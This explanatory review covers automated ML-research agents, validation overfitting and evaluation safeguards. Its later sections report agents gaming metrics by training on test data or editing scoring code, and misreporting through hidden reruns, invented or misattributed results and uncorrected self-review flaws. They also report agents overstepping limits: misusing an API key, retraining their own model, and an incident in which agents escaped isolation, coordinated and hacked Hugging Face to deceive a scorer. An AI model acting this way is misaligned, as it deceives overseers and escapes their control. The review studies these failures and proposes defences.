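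With the 4,000 leaderboard answers used in the experiment, 400 random submissions should produce a vote that is right about 57% of the time, while the best single submission would be right only about 52% of the time. On other questions, the vote is right 50% of the time. The vote's false gain grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*) for *k* submissions and *n* answers, while the false gain from picking the best of *k* candidates fixed in advance grows only with √(log *k*/*n*).

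An agent that combines the candidates with the best validation scores does something similar, although its candidates have usually learned something real.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Both remedies from 2015 limit how much each answer reveals about the held-out data. In the reusable holdout, the agent can use the training data freely, but it can consult the held-out data only through a program called Thresholdout. The program works as follows:

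1. It computes the model's average score on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01 plus a small random amount, it returns the training score. The agent learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

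Only models that overfit use up the budget, so the program can answer a very large number of questions as long as few models overfit. That condition is hard to meet with large neural networks, which often score far better on their training data than on other data. Dwork and colleagues note that another estimate, such as one from a second validation set, can replace the training score.

The Ladder, a simpler method, stores the best score so far and releases a new score only if it beats the stored one by a margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the participant learns nothing from small fluctuations. One version sets the margin automatically by comparing the new model with the best one on each example and dividing the standard deviation of the differences by √*n*.

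This margin is lenient, since a model that is no better would pass a single comparison about 15% of the time. But each lucky pass raises the score the next model has to beat, so the number of false improvements grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition and obtained almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system.

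Both methods evaluate the finished model, not the code that trained it. A lucky seed can produce a model that really is better, even if the change to the training code had no effect. This matters when the loop keeps the code and uses it to train again.

### How much do research agents overfit?

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between validation and test scores on 22 of the MLE-bench competitions. They gave each agent 24 hours per competition in a test environment called AIRA-dojo. The medal rate implied by the agent AIDE's own validation scores kept rising, while its medal rate on the hidden tests levelled off and then fell slightly.

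The agents normally submitted the candidate with the best validation score. Choosing the one with the best test score instead would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. For two of the four agents, using test scores throughout the search brought no further gain, so their loss came from the final choice. The 9 to 13 points overstate what a better selection rule could achieve, because the highest of many test scores is also partly due to luck.

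In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) investigated why the earlier setup reported false progress. Each candidate's program split the data itself and reported its own score, so a candidate could win because its split was easy. AIRA2 scores every candidate on the same examples, hides the answers from the agents and keeps a separate set of examples for the final choice. An easy or hard split then affects all candidates, so its effect largely cancels out when the system compares them.

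The table shows the average percentile that the system would have reached among the human entrants in 30 competitions:

| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents split the data and report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed split with hidden answers | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With the fixed split, test results kept improving over the extra two days, even when the system made its final choice by the score it had been optimising. Using a separate set for that choice made little difference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy, inconsistent scoring caused the earlier decline, rather than agents fitting the validation data too closely. They add that real overfitting may still appear when agents have more compute.

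*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) also found little overfitting. Agents running on Claude Opus worked on eight datasets for up to several hundred iterations, and their validation scores stayed close to their scores on hidden data. The researchers then repeated the runs with a version of the Ladder that told the agents only whether a model had beaten the best so far. The agents did as well or slightly better on all eight datasets, so they had not needed the exact scores.

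With such limited feedback, there are only about 14 million ways to reach a seventh improvement in 50 attempts, if the first model counts as an improvement. With 5,000 validation examples, this is few enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the measured accuracy of the seventh improved model is within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy. A tighter calculation gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, depending on the dataset and the checkpoint.

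Bertran and colleagues think the agents avoided overfitting because successful methods are simple. They gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the method in at most 32 tokens, but no validation data. At 38 of 41 checkpoints, the fresh agent's model came within 5% of the original's score or beat it.

The result changed when the researchers gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was then more than 10% better than the score on hidden data. Fresh agents working from short descriptions failed to match any of those 38. They also failed at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, so this test gives some false alarms.

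These results suggest that severe overfitting is unlikely when the evaluator is fixed, the answers are hidden and the validation set has thousands of examples. They do not rule out small false gains. A mature production system may accept improvements of a tenth of a percentage point, which is much smaller than the guaranteed margins.

### The KEEP ratchet

*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes this risk in a production system. The Chinese internet company NetEase uses AutoLR to develop recommendation models for DASHEN, its gaming-community app. The system works alone up to the offline evaluation, then engineers decide which candidates to test on users.

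AutoLR computes how much each candidate raises a combined score over the current code. If the candidate does not harm certain protected metrics, one of three things happens:

- **KEEP:** The gain reaches an upper threshold. The change becomes part of the code from which later experiments start.
- **PACK:** The gain reaches only a lower threshold. The system stores the candidate but leaves the code as it was.
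- **DISCARD:** The gain is too small, and the system rejects the candidate.

If the loop keeps a change by mistake, every later experiment starts from that change. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting risk the "KEEP ratchet", in which the loop adds one lucky change after another and the record looks like steady progress.

AutoLR can raise its upper threshold when repeated runs show a lot of noise. In the audited configuration, this feature was off and the system had no usable noise measurements, so a single run above a fixed threshold was enough for a KEEP.

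The audit recovered 1,586 completed evaluations from several months of logs. Most records did not include the threshold used at the time, so the researchers applied a common threshold of 0.001 afterwards. In one part of the app, 4.7% of 810 score changes crossed this threshold, while the system had kept 3.8% of the candidates. In another part, 8.5% of 773 score changes crossed it, while the system had kept 5.0% of the candidates.

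The middle half of all score changes covered a range of 0.0012 to 0.0013, slightly more than the threshold. This range includes both real differences between candidates and noise. Separating the two would require repeated evaluations of the same code, and the logs contain too few of these. The audit therefore shows that false acceptances could accumulate, but not how many did.

Nine launches of models from AutoLR had positive results with real users, so at least some of its candidates were probably real improvements. The logs do not reliably link those launches to particular offline scores, so we cannot tell from them how many KEEP decisions were right.

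### A worked example

Suppose an agent proposes 800 changes that do nothing. For each one, the harness measures both the current code and the changed code, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.0006. A threshold of 0.001 is 1.67 standard deviations above zero, so a useless change has a 4.8% chance of passing, and about 38 will pass. Their average measured gain is 0.00125, so the log will record a total gain of about 0.048 even though nothing has improved.

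That pass rate is almost the same as the 4.7% in AutoLR's audit. If the noise were 0.0003 instead, fewer than one useless change in 800 would pass, and nearly all of the 4.7% would be real improvements. The audit doesn't include a noise measurement, so the 4.7% is consistent with either noise level.

Harmful changes can pass too. If each of the 800 changes lowered the true score by 0.0002, about 18 would still cross the threshold. Together, those would lower the true score by 0.0036, while the log would show a gain of at least 0.018.

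A second independent test removes most of these errors. Of the 38 useless changes that passed once, only about two would pass again. The harness has to repeat only those 38 comparisons, which adds about 5% to the compute. The second test needs a new seed and, ideally, different validation data, because a change that suits the first data will suit it again.

The stricter rule also rejects some real improvements. A true gain of exactly 0.001 passes one test half the time and both tests a quarter of the time. A true gain of 0.002 passes both tests 91% of the time.

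Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar rule for AutoLR. A candidate would need a confirming run under the same conditions before the system could label it KEEP, and the system would not change the code without a valid noise measurement. In the meantime, it could label promising candidates PACK. They have not yet tested these safeguards.

### Fresh baselines and stored scores

The example assumes that the harness measures the current code again for every comparison. Many loops instead reuse the score from the run in which that code won, and that score is usually lucky.

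With the same noise, a single measurement has a standard deviation of about 0.0004. The first useless change to pass will typically have a stored score about 0.001 above its true value. The next useless change must beat that score by another 0.001, so its measurement must be about 0.002, or five standard deviations, too high. The 800 useless changes would then usually produce one false acceptance instead of 38. The AutoLR paper describes an accepted measurement as the reference for later experiments, which suggests that AutoLR compares new results with a stored score. If so, its false gains may accumulate more slowly than in the example.

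Stored scores have the opposite fault of blocking real progress. After that one lucky acceptance, a change with a true gain of 0.001 has less than a 1% chance of passing, compared with 50% if the stored score were accurate. The agent seems to have run out of ideas, when in fact a lucky measurement has set the stored score too high. Measuring the incumbent several times and storing the average avoids both faults.

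Amazon's slow system compared each candidate with a stored best score plus a margin. Its peak Recall@6 of 6.90% came from the best of 11 evaluation dates. Chandran and colleagues report that the same model averaged 6.18% over all 11, with a standard deviation of 0.28 points. A later model with a true average of 6.5% would be a real improvement, but on a typical date it would probably score below the stored 6.90%.

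The score on the best date was about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, whereas the best of 11 random scores would be about 1.6 above. That high score could still be due to chance, or to the search having chosen the model by its score on that date.

### Measuring the noise first

Repeat runs can also change conclusions about the agents. The best scores from AlphaLab's five identical campaigns differed by up to 0.056 bits per byte. Each campaign was a complete search, so this spread includes differences in the agent's choices as well as training noise. Retraining a single model five times would probably give a smaller spread.

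Hogan and colleagues also ran one campaign without the playbook, the file in which AlphaLab records what it has learned. That campaign scored 0.994, which they describe as 2.5% worse than the full system's 0.970. But the five campaigns with the playbook also averaged 0.994, so this comparison provides no evidence that the playbook helped. Skipping the initial study of the data gave 1.091, far worse than any of the five campaigns, so that step probably helped.

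*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent for aerospace control problems whose harness measures the noise in the score before crediting any improvement, by running an unchanged baseline with several seeds. During the search, each candidate gets one low-compute run, and the harness treats differences smaller than the noise as ties. At the end, it reruns the reported best with new seeds and credits the gain only if it clearly exceeds the noise. It then removes the agent's edits one at a time to find which ones matter, which would also remove useless changes that a loop that keeps the best result had accepted.

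Sometimes no candidate's gain over the baseline is clearly larger than the noise. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), almost every serious candidate scored within noise of the baseline. In one run, the agent tried to stop at such a candidate, but a separate control program made it continue. In another, the program made the agent try more combinations and then kept the baseline. A loop that took the highest score would have reported an improvement in both runs.

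*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) attributes the problem to using one score both to guide the search and to certify the result. It recommends separating the two, as in fuzz testing, which finds software faults by feeding a program many altered inputs. A measure of how much of the program has run, which takes little compute, guides the search, and a separate, protected check decides whether a fault is real. In model development, validation data can guide the search and held-out test data can certify the result.

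## Do agents game the metric, misreport their work or exceed their permissions?

Agents do all three, though how often depends heavily on the model and the setup. Gaming the metric, also called reward hacking, means raising the score in a way the task setter did not intend. An agent misreports when its write-up differs from what it did, and exceeds its permissions when it uses data, accounts or machines that nobody meant it to use. A precaution against one may not prevent another. For example, an agent confined to its sandbox can still write a false report.

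### Gaming the score

PostTrainBench, in which agents train a small language model for one test, has two main rules: an agent may not train on the test questions, and it may not submit a different model from the one it received. The agents often repeated these rules in their reasoning and mostly trained on other datasets. In one run, Claude noticed that the developer's finished version of the model would do well, then reread its instructions and went back to the base model. Even so, when Rank and colleagues extended the benchmark to more agents, they found 23 cases of contamination, meaning that test material had reached the training data. The agents did this in several ways:

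- Some loaded the test directly. MiniMax M2.5 trained on all 448 questions of a graduate-level science test, repeated ten times, and a comment in its code gave overfitting as the purpose.
- Others copied questions into a script as "synthetic" examples. Claude Opus 4.6 once added a suffix to the function names in copied programming problems and left everything else the same.
- Opus also looked up which test questions its model had failed and generated training examples for those failures.
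- In another run, Opus used a public dataset that already contained problems derived from the test.

Studying a model's failures and adding data to correct them is normal with validation data, but it counts as contamination here because PostTrainBench lets agents test their models on the same questions that decide the final result. The public dataset may have been an accident.

Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of the 23 cases, a rate of 14% over its 84 runs, and eight of them involved one programming test. GPT-5.3 Codex had one substantive case. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding such shortcuts. Opus did have the highest score on the benchmark, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest and no violations. Opus had three times as many runs as MiniMax M2.5 or Kimi K2.5, so its larger count does not necessarily mean a higher rate than theirs.

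After several failed attempts to train the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, the agent Kimi K2.5 submitted a downloaded copy of the developer's finished version as its own. It stated this openly in its script: "we'll use the instruct model as our final submission."

The benchmark's AI judge found these violations by reading each run's code, training scripts and data preparation. Flagged runs get no credit, but the judge may miss some violations and wrongly flag honest runs. Several of the violations it caught were easy to recognise because the agents had described them in comments, but comments usually don't reveal contamination through a public dataset. One agent changed the scoring code in an early version of the benchmark, which had simpler instructions and no judge.

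Agents can also game a metric without breaking any rule. In Amazon's fast system, the agent found that it could raise weighted coherence, the similarity of books within a cluster, by enlarging the set of codes available for labelling clusters (the codebook). More codes produced smaller clusters of more similar books. But at the deeper levels, many clusters shrank to a single book, which made the hierarchy useless for finding related books.

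Chandran and colleagues responded by restricting the number of levels and adding a measure of how usable the clusters were, but none of the 15 runs met all three targets for coherence, genre purity and median cluster size. They conclude that the targets conflict, so better tuning would not have helped. The agent kept optimising without ever questioning whether the targets were achievable.

They also argue that the slow system could not have this problem because it optimised only one score. But a single score can also be a poor measure of what the product needs, and without a second measure the engineers would have had no figures to show the conflict.

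### Reports that hide how a result arose

The fullest evidence of misreporting comes from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results, published in October. Agents had to invent a method for post-training language models. The researchers compared the agents' methods with SDPO, a recent method invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

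Neither agent's method came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, but made training much slower. When the researchers compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. That gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

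Both agents reported better results than these. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which selects for lucky runs. Reruns are legitimate if the report gives the average, or at least the number of runs. Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the metrics, and Sol's did not mention them.

In the transcripts, both agents recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Both reports also described the new methods in detail, although the methods had little effect. They barely acknowledged earlier work that the agents had drawn on in their reasoning.

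Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any agent by partly rebuilding SDPO. It had searched the supplied code for the name but did not report this use of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. The change it presented as its main innovation contributed little to its score. Neither model matched the original paper's result.

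The percentages come from a single target method and a few agents, so another target could give very different results. The evidence of misreporting is stronger because the researchers could compare each report with the transcript. Someone who read only Sol's report could not have discovered the reruns.

### Invented results

An older test found a cruder form of misreporting. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gave ten machine-learning research tasks to Claude Code running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of them, the agent reported results from synthetic or placeholder data instead of from the experiments it claimed to have run.

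In the logs, this often began when an experiment stopped with a runtime error or a missing dependency that the agent could not fix. The agent then wrote code that produced plausible results instead of reporting the failure, and the final paper presented those results as findings. It sometimes did this even when its instructions explicitly forbade invented results.

Human reviewers caught some of these cases because the numbers were implausible. One noticed a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should have scored about 0.5. An AI judge that could also read the code and logs found more, and the count of eight comes from that judge. The sample is small, and the model dates from early 2025. Stronger agents can now repair many of the crashes that led to invented results, so they should have fewer occasions to invent them.

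### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined more recent agents, using papers from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in the physical and computational sciences. A judge running on GPT-6 Astra had already checked whether each follow-up was a faithful account of the work, and only 21 of the 135 passed.

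Most failures were mismatches between the paper and the work behind it. The described method did not match the code in 52% of the judge's checks, and the reported numbers failed 38% of the checks on where they came from. One paper reported 400 training epochs when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten random seeds when the agent had used nine. Overt cheating was rare, as the checks for hard-coded results and for outside code each failed about 1% of the time.

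Human annotators tried to trace 256 numbers from 18 papers back to the agents' result files. They set aside 45 that were not results, such as settings. Of the other 211, 158 came from the right source and 53 did not. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and the annotators could not find the other six anywhere. The sample deliberately included many numbers that were easy to verify. After correction for this, an estimated 81% of unsupported numbers are real values attributed to the wrong experiment, metric or run.

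One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another attributed a baseline result to the proposed method, and a third reported the score from one seed as the average of three. A reported "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a log line showing that a step took 1.57 seconds.

A simple search of the files cannot catch such mistakes, because the number is there. In this sample, it would have accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a checker that uses no language model and works as follows:

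1. It finds every place in the result files where the reported value occurs.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the label of each stored value, such as the name of the metric and the file.
3. It repeats the comparison with ten slightly different values.
4. It certifies the number only if the labels match well enough and the real value matches better than all ten false ones.

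Of the 85 certified numbers, 78 (92%) had the right source. But only about a quarter of all results are certified, and most of the rest are also correct, so a missing certificate is a reason for someone to check the result, not evidence of an error.

The researchers ran the checker on 99 of the papers. Its results and the judge's were as follows:

| Agent's model | Papers that passed the judge, out of 15 | Average share of numbers certified |
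|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 14% |
| Six other models | 0 | 8% to 17% |

Astra's first place should be treated with some caution because the judge ran on the same model, but the checker also put the two OpenAI models far ahead. A second judge, running on Claude Opus 5.5, ranked OpenAI's, Anthropic's and the open-weight models in the same order as the first judge did. It passed 12 of 30 papers, compared with the first judge's 6, so the pass rate of 21 in 135 depends partly on the judge.

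Papers that passed took a median of 2.3 hours and papers that failed took 9.2, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for each paper's agent and task. The agents that worked longer also reported less accurately, so a shorter time limit would probably not have made them more accurate.

### Deceit, confusion or pressure to finish?

To call a false report deceit, we need evidence that the agent recognised the truth and reported something else to mislead. The InnovationEval transcripts come close to providing it, since both agents recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Owen and Bye still leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. An agent may note a concern early in a run and lose track of it before writing the report.

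The renamed functions in PostTrainBench also look like an attempt at concealment. But Opus 4.6 labelled other copied questions as exact copies in its own code, and Kimi K2.5 wrote down that it was substituting a model. An agent trying to hide these things from anyone reading the code would be unlikely to leave such notes.

Some cases look more like confusion. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained base models on the questions from a function-calling test, and did so with three of the four models. The website that hosts the test stores these questions under the name "train", so they are easy to mistake for training data.

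Misplaced numbers could also come from careless record-keeping, and a number's source does not show why the agent used it. For example, an agent could credit its new method with the baseline's score by mistake or on purpose. One way to tell would be to check whether the errors favor the agent's own method more often than they hurt it, since honest mistakes should do both. The annotators recorded each number's source but not whether the mistake helped the agent.

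Many of the worst cases followed repeated failure. The agent in MLR-Bench invented results after its experiments crashed, and Kimi K2.5 submitted the downloaded model after its own training had produced nothing usable. Chen and colleagues suspect that the coding agent has learned to prioritize output that looks complete over output that is correct. If training rewards finished tasks and seldom rewards an honest report of failure, a model could learn to do this without intending to deceive.

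OpenAI has some direct evidence that training can encourage gaming. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run for one of the company's internal models, and that the training then reinforced them. In one case, an agent told to recreate a software package copied the original instead and received a high reward.

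Transcripts and logs can show what an agent did, what it wrote while working and what it left out of its report. They are weaker evidence of why it acted that way, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect the process that produced its actions. The cause matters more for preventing future false results than for deciding whether to trust a particular result. For example, renaming a misleading dataset would help a confused agent but would not stop an agent from hiding its failures if it had learned to do so.

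### Keys and models within reach

PostTrainBench gives agents a key to OpenAI's paid service because some of its tests use a GPT model as the grader. A note in the evaluation script forbids any other use. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged this rule and switched to public data. Several training attempts then produced garbled text. Around the seventh hour, it used the key to generate training examples and did not mention the rule again.

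Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context window. They found only one such case, but only a written instruction guarded against misuse of a working key.

An agent may also change a model that nobody asked it to touch. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular in September 2026, describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent had a routine software-maintenance task. The application used an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers anyone can download and alter. The agent retrained this model and deployed the new version without being told to do either. The same model also powered future instances of the agent, so the agent had in effect modified its successors.

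The experiments were designed to find conditions that make this behaviour more likely, so they do not show how often it would happen in ordinary work. They also showed that such retraining can remove a model's learned refusals and store information in it that someone could later recover. Tests of the application's features might miss both changes.

### The July 2026 incident

The most serious known case happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The tests had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Many got around both restrictions, shared information on an improvised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. They also gained access to some of OpenAI's own research computers. According to OpenAI, an internal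 research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible, and no person directed the attack.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at one week in July, so they did not examine everything that came before or after.

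They found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could deceive it, rather than to steal the answers. Many agents had already obtained answers by cheating but expected the scorer to also check how they got them. OpenAI says its version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they kept working. A few recognised the attack as unethical and refused to take part. But Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents were active on the board as the attack grew, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in.

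People at OpenAI had several chances to intervene. One team noticed agents exchanging messages in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team closed some of the routes the agents had used and rebuilt the affected service, and the tests then resumed.

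Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was under way. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's security team detected suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the break-in the next day.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. It also isolated its test systems more strictly. Automated monitors must now read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that its current monitors would have alerted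 the security team more than a day before the break-in.

An agent that tunes a recommendation model is much less likely to do anything like this. These agents had hacking tasks and reduced safeguards, and OpenAI found that its usual ChatGPT harness and instructions can make such attacks over 100 times less likely. But Hsiao (2026), in *Lab self-investigations show AI agents improvising past their own guardrails*, notes that Anthropic has also reported agents exceeding their limits in internal tests with weakened safeguards. Automated model development can also involve many agents, shared services, goals that may be impossible and long periods without supervision.

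### Precautions for an unattended run

In most of these cases, the agent broke a rule that existed only as an instruction, or used access that it did not need. Ordinary computer security can remove much of this risk:

- Run each agent in its own sandbox, with no internet access or with access only to approved addresses. Treat any service that several runs share as a possible route between them, since OpenAI's agents communicated through one.
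- Make the original data and the evaluator read-only, and keep the held-out answers outside the sandbox. The agent can submit its model or predictions and receive a score. It can then neither edit the scoring code nor train on the hidden answers, though it could still find a public test online if it has internet access.
- Remove passwords and access keys from files, settings and logs. If scoring needs a paid service, let a separate program hold the key and make the calls. Keep permission to replace a live model away from the agent too, unless deployment is part of its task.
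- Set spending limits in the cloud account or the job scheduler, with separate caps on GPU time, model calls and storage. The agent can forget a limit in its instructions, but it cannot spend past one that the account enforces.
- Allow only vetted packages, in fixed versions, from a source that the agent cannot alter. An installed package can run its own code with all of the agent's permissions, so a malicious one could misuse anything the agent can reach.

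These measures do little to prevent misreporting. The agents in InnovationEval had no internet access and still gave misleading accounts of their reruns. To catch this, the harness needs to record every training run, including abandoned ones, in a log that the agent cannot edit. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated from the July incident, agents had disguised some of their commands. The instructions should also let the agent stop and report failure, as OpenAI now trains its models to do when a task is broken or impossible.

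## Can a second AI replace the human reviewer?

Comparing an agent's report with what the agent actually did is slow work for a person, and a second AI could take it over. How well this works depends on what the reviewer already knows and what it can open:

| Reviewer | What it sees | Why it may miss a fault |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that did the work | Its own report and its memory of the run | It starts from the assumptions that led to the fault |
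| A fresh agent with only the report | The author's account | The evidence against a claim may be in the code or logs |
| A fresh agent that can open the code, logs and data and rerun them | The evidence itself | Similar training may have given it the same misconceptions |

### Leniency towards familiar work

Language models tend to review their own work leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) cites earlier research in which models corrected errors from other sources but missed the same errors in their own output. In the paper's experiments, models were most lenient towards incorrect code and harmful actions.

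A model that reviews its own work in a new session no longer sees its earlier reasoning, but its training is the same. Switching to a different model may not remove the bias either. According to *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), AI judges give higher ratings to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Predictability may not fully explain the bias, though. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges on a coding benchmark still favoured their own answers over others that were about equally predictable.

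The bias also depends on the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested four models on revisions with verifiable requirements and found little or no favouritism. An AI reviewer is therefore probably more reliable when it checks a claim against a log than when it rates a paper's quality.

### Finding a flaw and reporting the result anyway

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined self-review on a large scale in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. Their benchmark, AutoResearchEval, released in August, has 100 tasks based on published papers in seven scientific fields. Each task describes what was known and what remained unresolved, but not what the paper found. In 30 tasks the agent has a score to improve, and the other 70 are open-ended. The agent plans the study, searches the literature, runs experiments, analyses the results, writes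 a report and reviews that report without human help.

The researchers tested eight combinations of harness and model. Six paired Claude Code with different models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The other two were Codex with GPT-5 mini and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each combination attempted every task once, which produced 800 trajectories, or complete records of a run.

Human experts sorted the failures they saw into 45 patterns. An AI judge then looked for these patterns in all 800 trajectories and found about 16 per trajectory. Engineering failures, such as crashes and broken commands, made up 7.9% of the findings. Most of the others were unsupported claims, shallow reasoning or shortcuts in the method.

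Six of the patterns concern the agent's review of its own work:

| Failure in self-review | Share of trajectories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a serious flaw but does not correct it | 82.5% | The agent calls its main finding uninterpretable, then puts it in the abstract |
| Misses a fatal flaw | 62.8% | The review praises a miscalculated figure as the strongest contribution |
| Only goes through the motions | 39.9% | The review fields still contain "To be filled in" |
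| Never challenges the main assumption | 38.2% | The agent takes its thesis from a published paper and does not question it |
| Invents a fault | 0.4% | The review casts doubt on a well-supported negative result |
| Games an automated reviewer | 0.1% | One borderline case |

The researchers call the most common failure "uncorrected self-awareness". In one case, an agent forecasting a building's heating and cooling load reported that a simple model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. But the neural network had barely learned anything, since it explained less than 8% of the variation in the data. In its own review, the agent called the comparison meaningless. Adding a fairer baseline would have taken one line of code, but the agent didn't add one and left the 22.4% figure in the abstract.

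The process did not require the agent to revise its report in response to the review. Fei and colleagues suggest that a harness could reject a report until the agent fixes the result or withdraws the claim, but they did not test this. They attribute the failures to the models rather than the harnesses because the same patterns appeared in all eight model-harness combinations. However, no model ran in more than one harness, so the study cannot separate the two causes.

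The 82.5% may also be too high. An ordinary program rejected any analysis in which the AI judge listed too few problems, normally fewer than 28 in total or fewer than three about self-review. After a rejection, the judge had to add at least five more. This quota probably led it to report some weak cases, although a separate labelling step limited the effect because it could leave a problem out of the 45 patterns. The researchers are also less confident in the labels for patterns that require judging an agent's reasoning, including this one.

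### What access adds

Fei and colleagues tested the judge by comparing its labels with those of three human experts on 50 trajectories. They also tested a simpler judge that received only the transcript and answered in a single call. Both judges ran on Claude Opus 5.

| Measure | Transcript only | Full access |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the experts | 84.6% | 92.1% |
| Share of the experts' findings that the judge also found | 63.5% | 80.7% |
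| Share of the judge's findings that the experts shared | 70.2% | 85.4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.53 | 0.75 |

The agreement percentages make both judges look better than they are. Most patterns are absent from most trajectories, so even a judge that guessed would often agree with the experts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means the judge does no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.68, so the judge with full access has a kappa of (0.921 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.75. The experts reached a kappa of 0.85 with each other, but only after five rounds of labelling and refining the definitions.

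The judge with full access could read the agent's code, data and complete log, and could rerun calculations that needed little compute. If a task had a scoring program, the judge could also see that program's code, every score the agent had requested and the hidden correct answers, which reviewers of real projects often lack.

The judge also had a detailed rubric and at least 90 minutes per trajectory, so access may not explain all of the improvement. The earlier study of four pitfalls is better evidence for the effect of access, because the same reviewer improved when it received the logs and code. The comparison with the experts may also somewhat favour the judge, since the researchers had refined the definitions on the same 50 trajectories.

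Some faults are almost impossible to spot by reading a report. On one task, the agent had to search for the best configuration of a quantum error-correction code. Its program contained a real search but by default skipped it and returned a stored answer. To notice this, a reviewer had to trace which part of the program ran. In another case, a report described a cross-check of 44 items that the agent's code had never performed. An AI grader that did not compare the report with the code gave the report full marks.

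### Papers that look good enough

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (May 2026), Zhang and colleagues compared reviewers on 117 papers written by Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an existing AI system, read only the papers and scored them on the ten-point scale used by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, slightly above the estimated average of 5.42 for human submissions.

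But this reviewer barely distinguishes good papers from bad ones. Human reviewers had scored a sample of accepted ICLR papers 1.52 points higher than a sample of rejected ones, while the AI reviewer's scores differed by only 0.25. It gives no verdict, so the researchers read each review and classified it as an acceptance or a rejection:

| Papers | Share the AI reviewer accepted |
|---|---|
| Human papers that ICLR accepted | 76% |
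| Human papers that ICLR rejected | 52% |
| Claude Code | 41% |
| Codex | 13% |
| Kimi Code | 5% |

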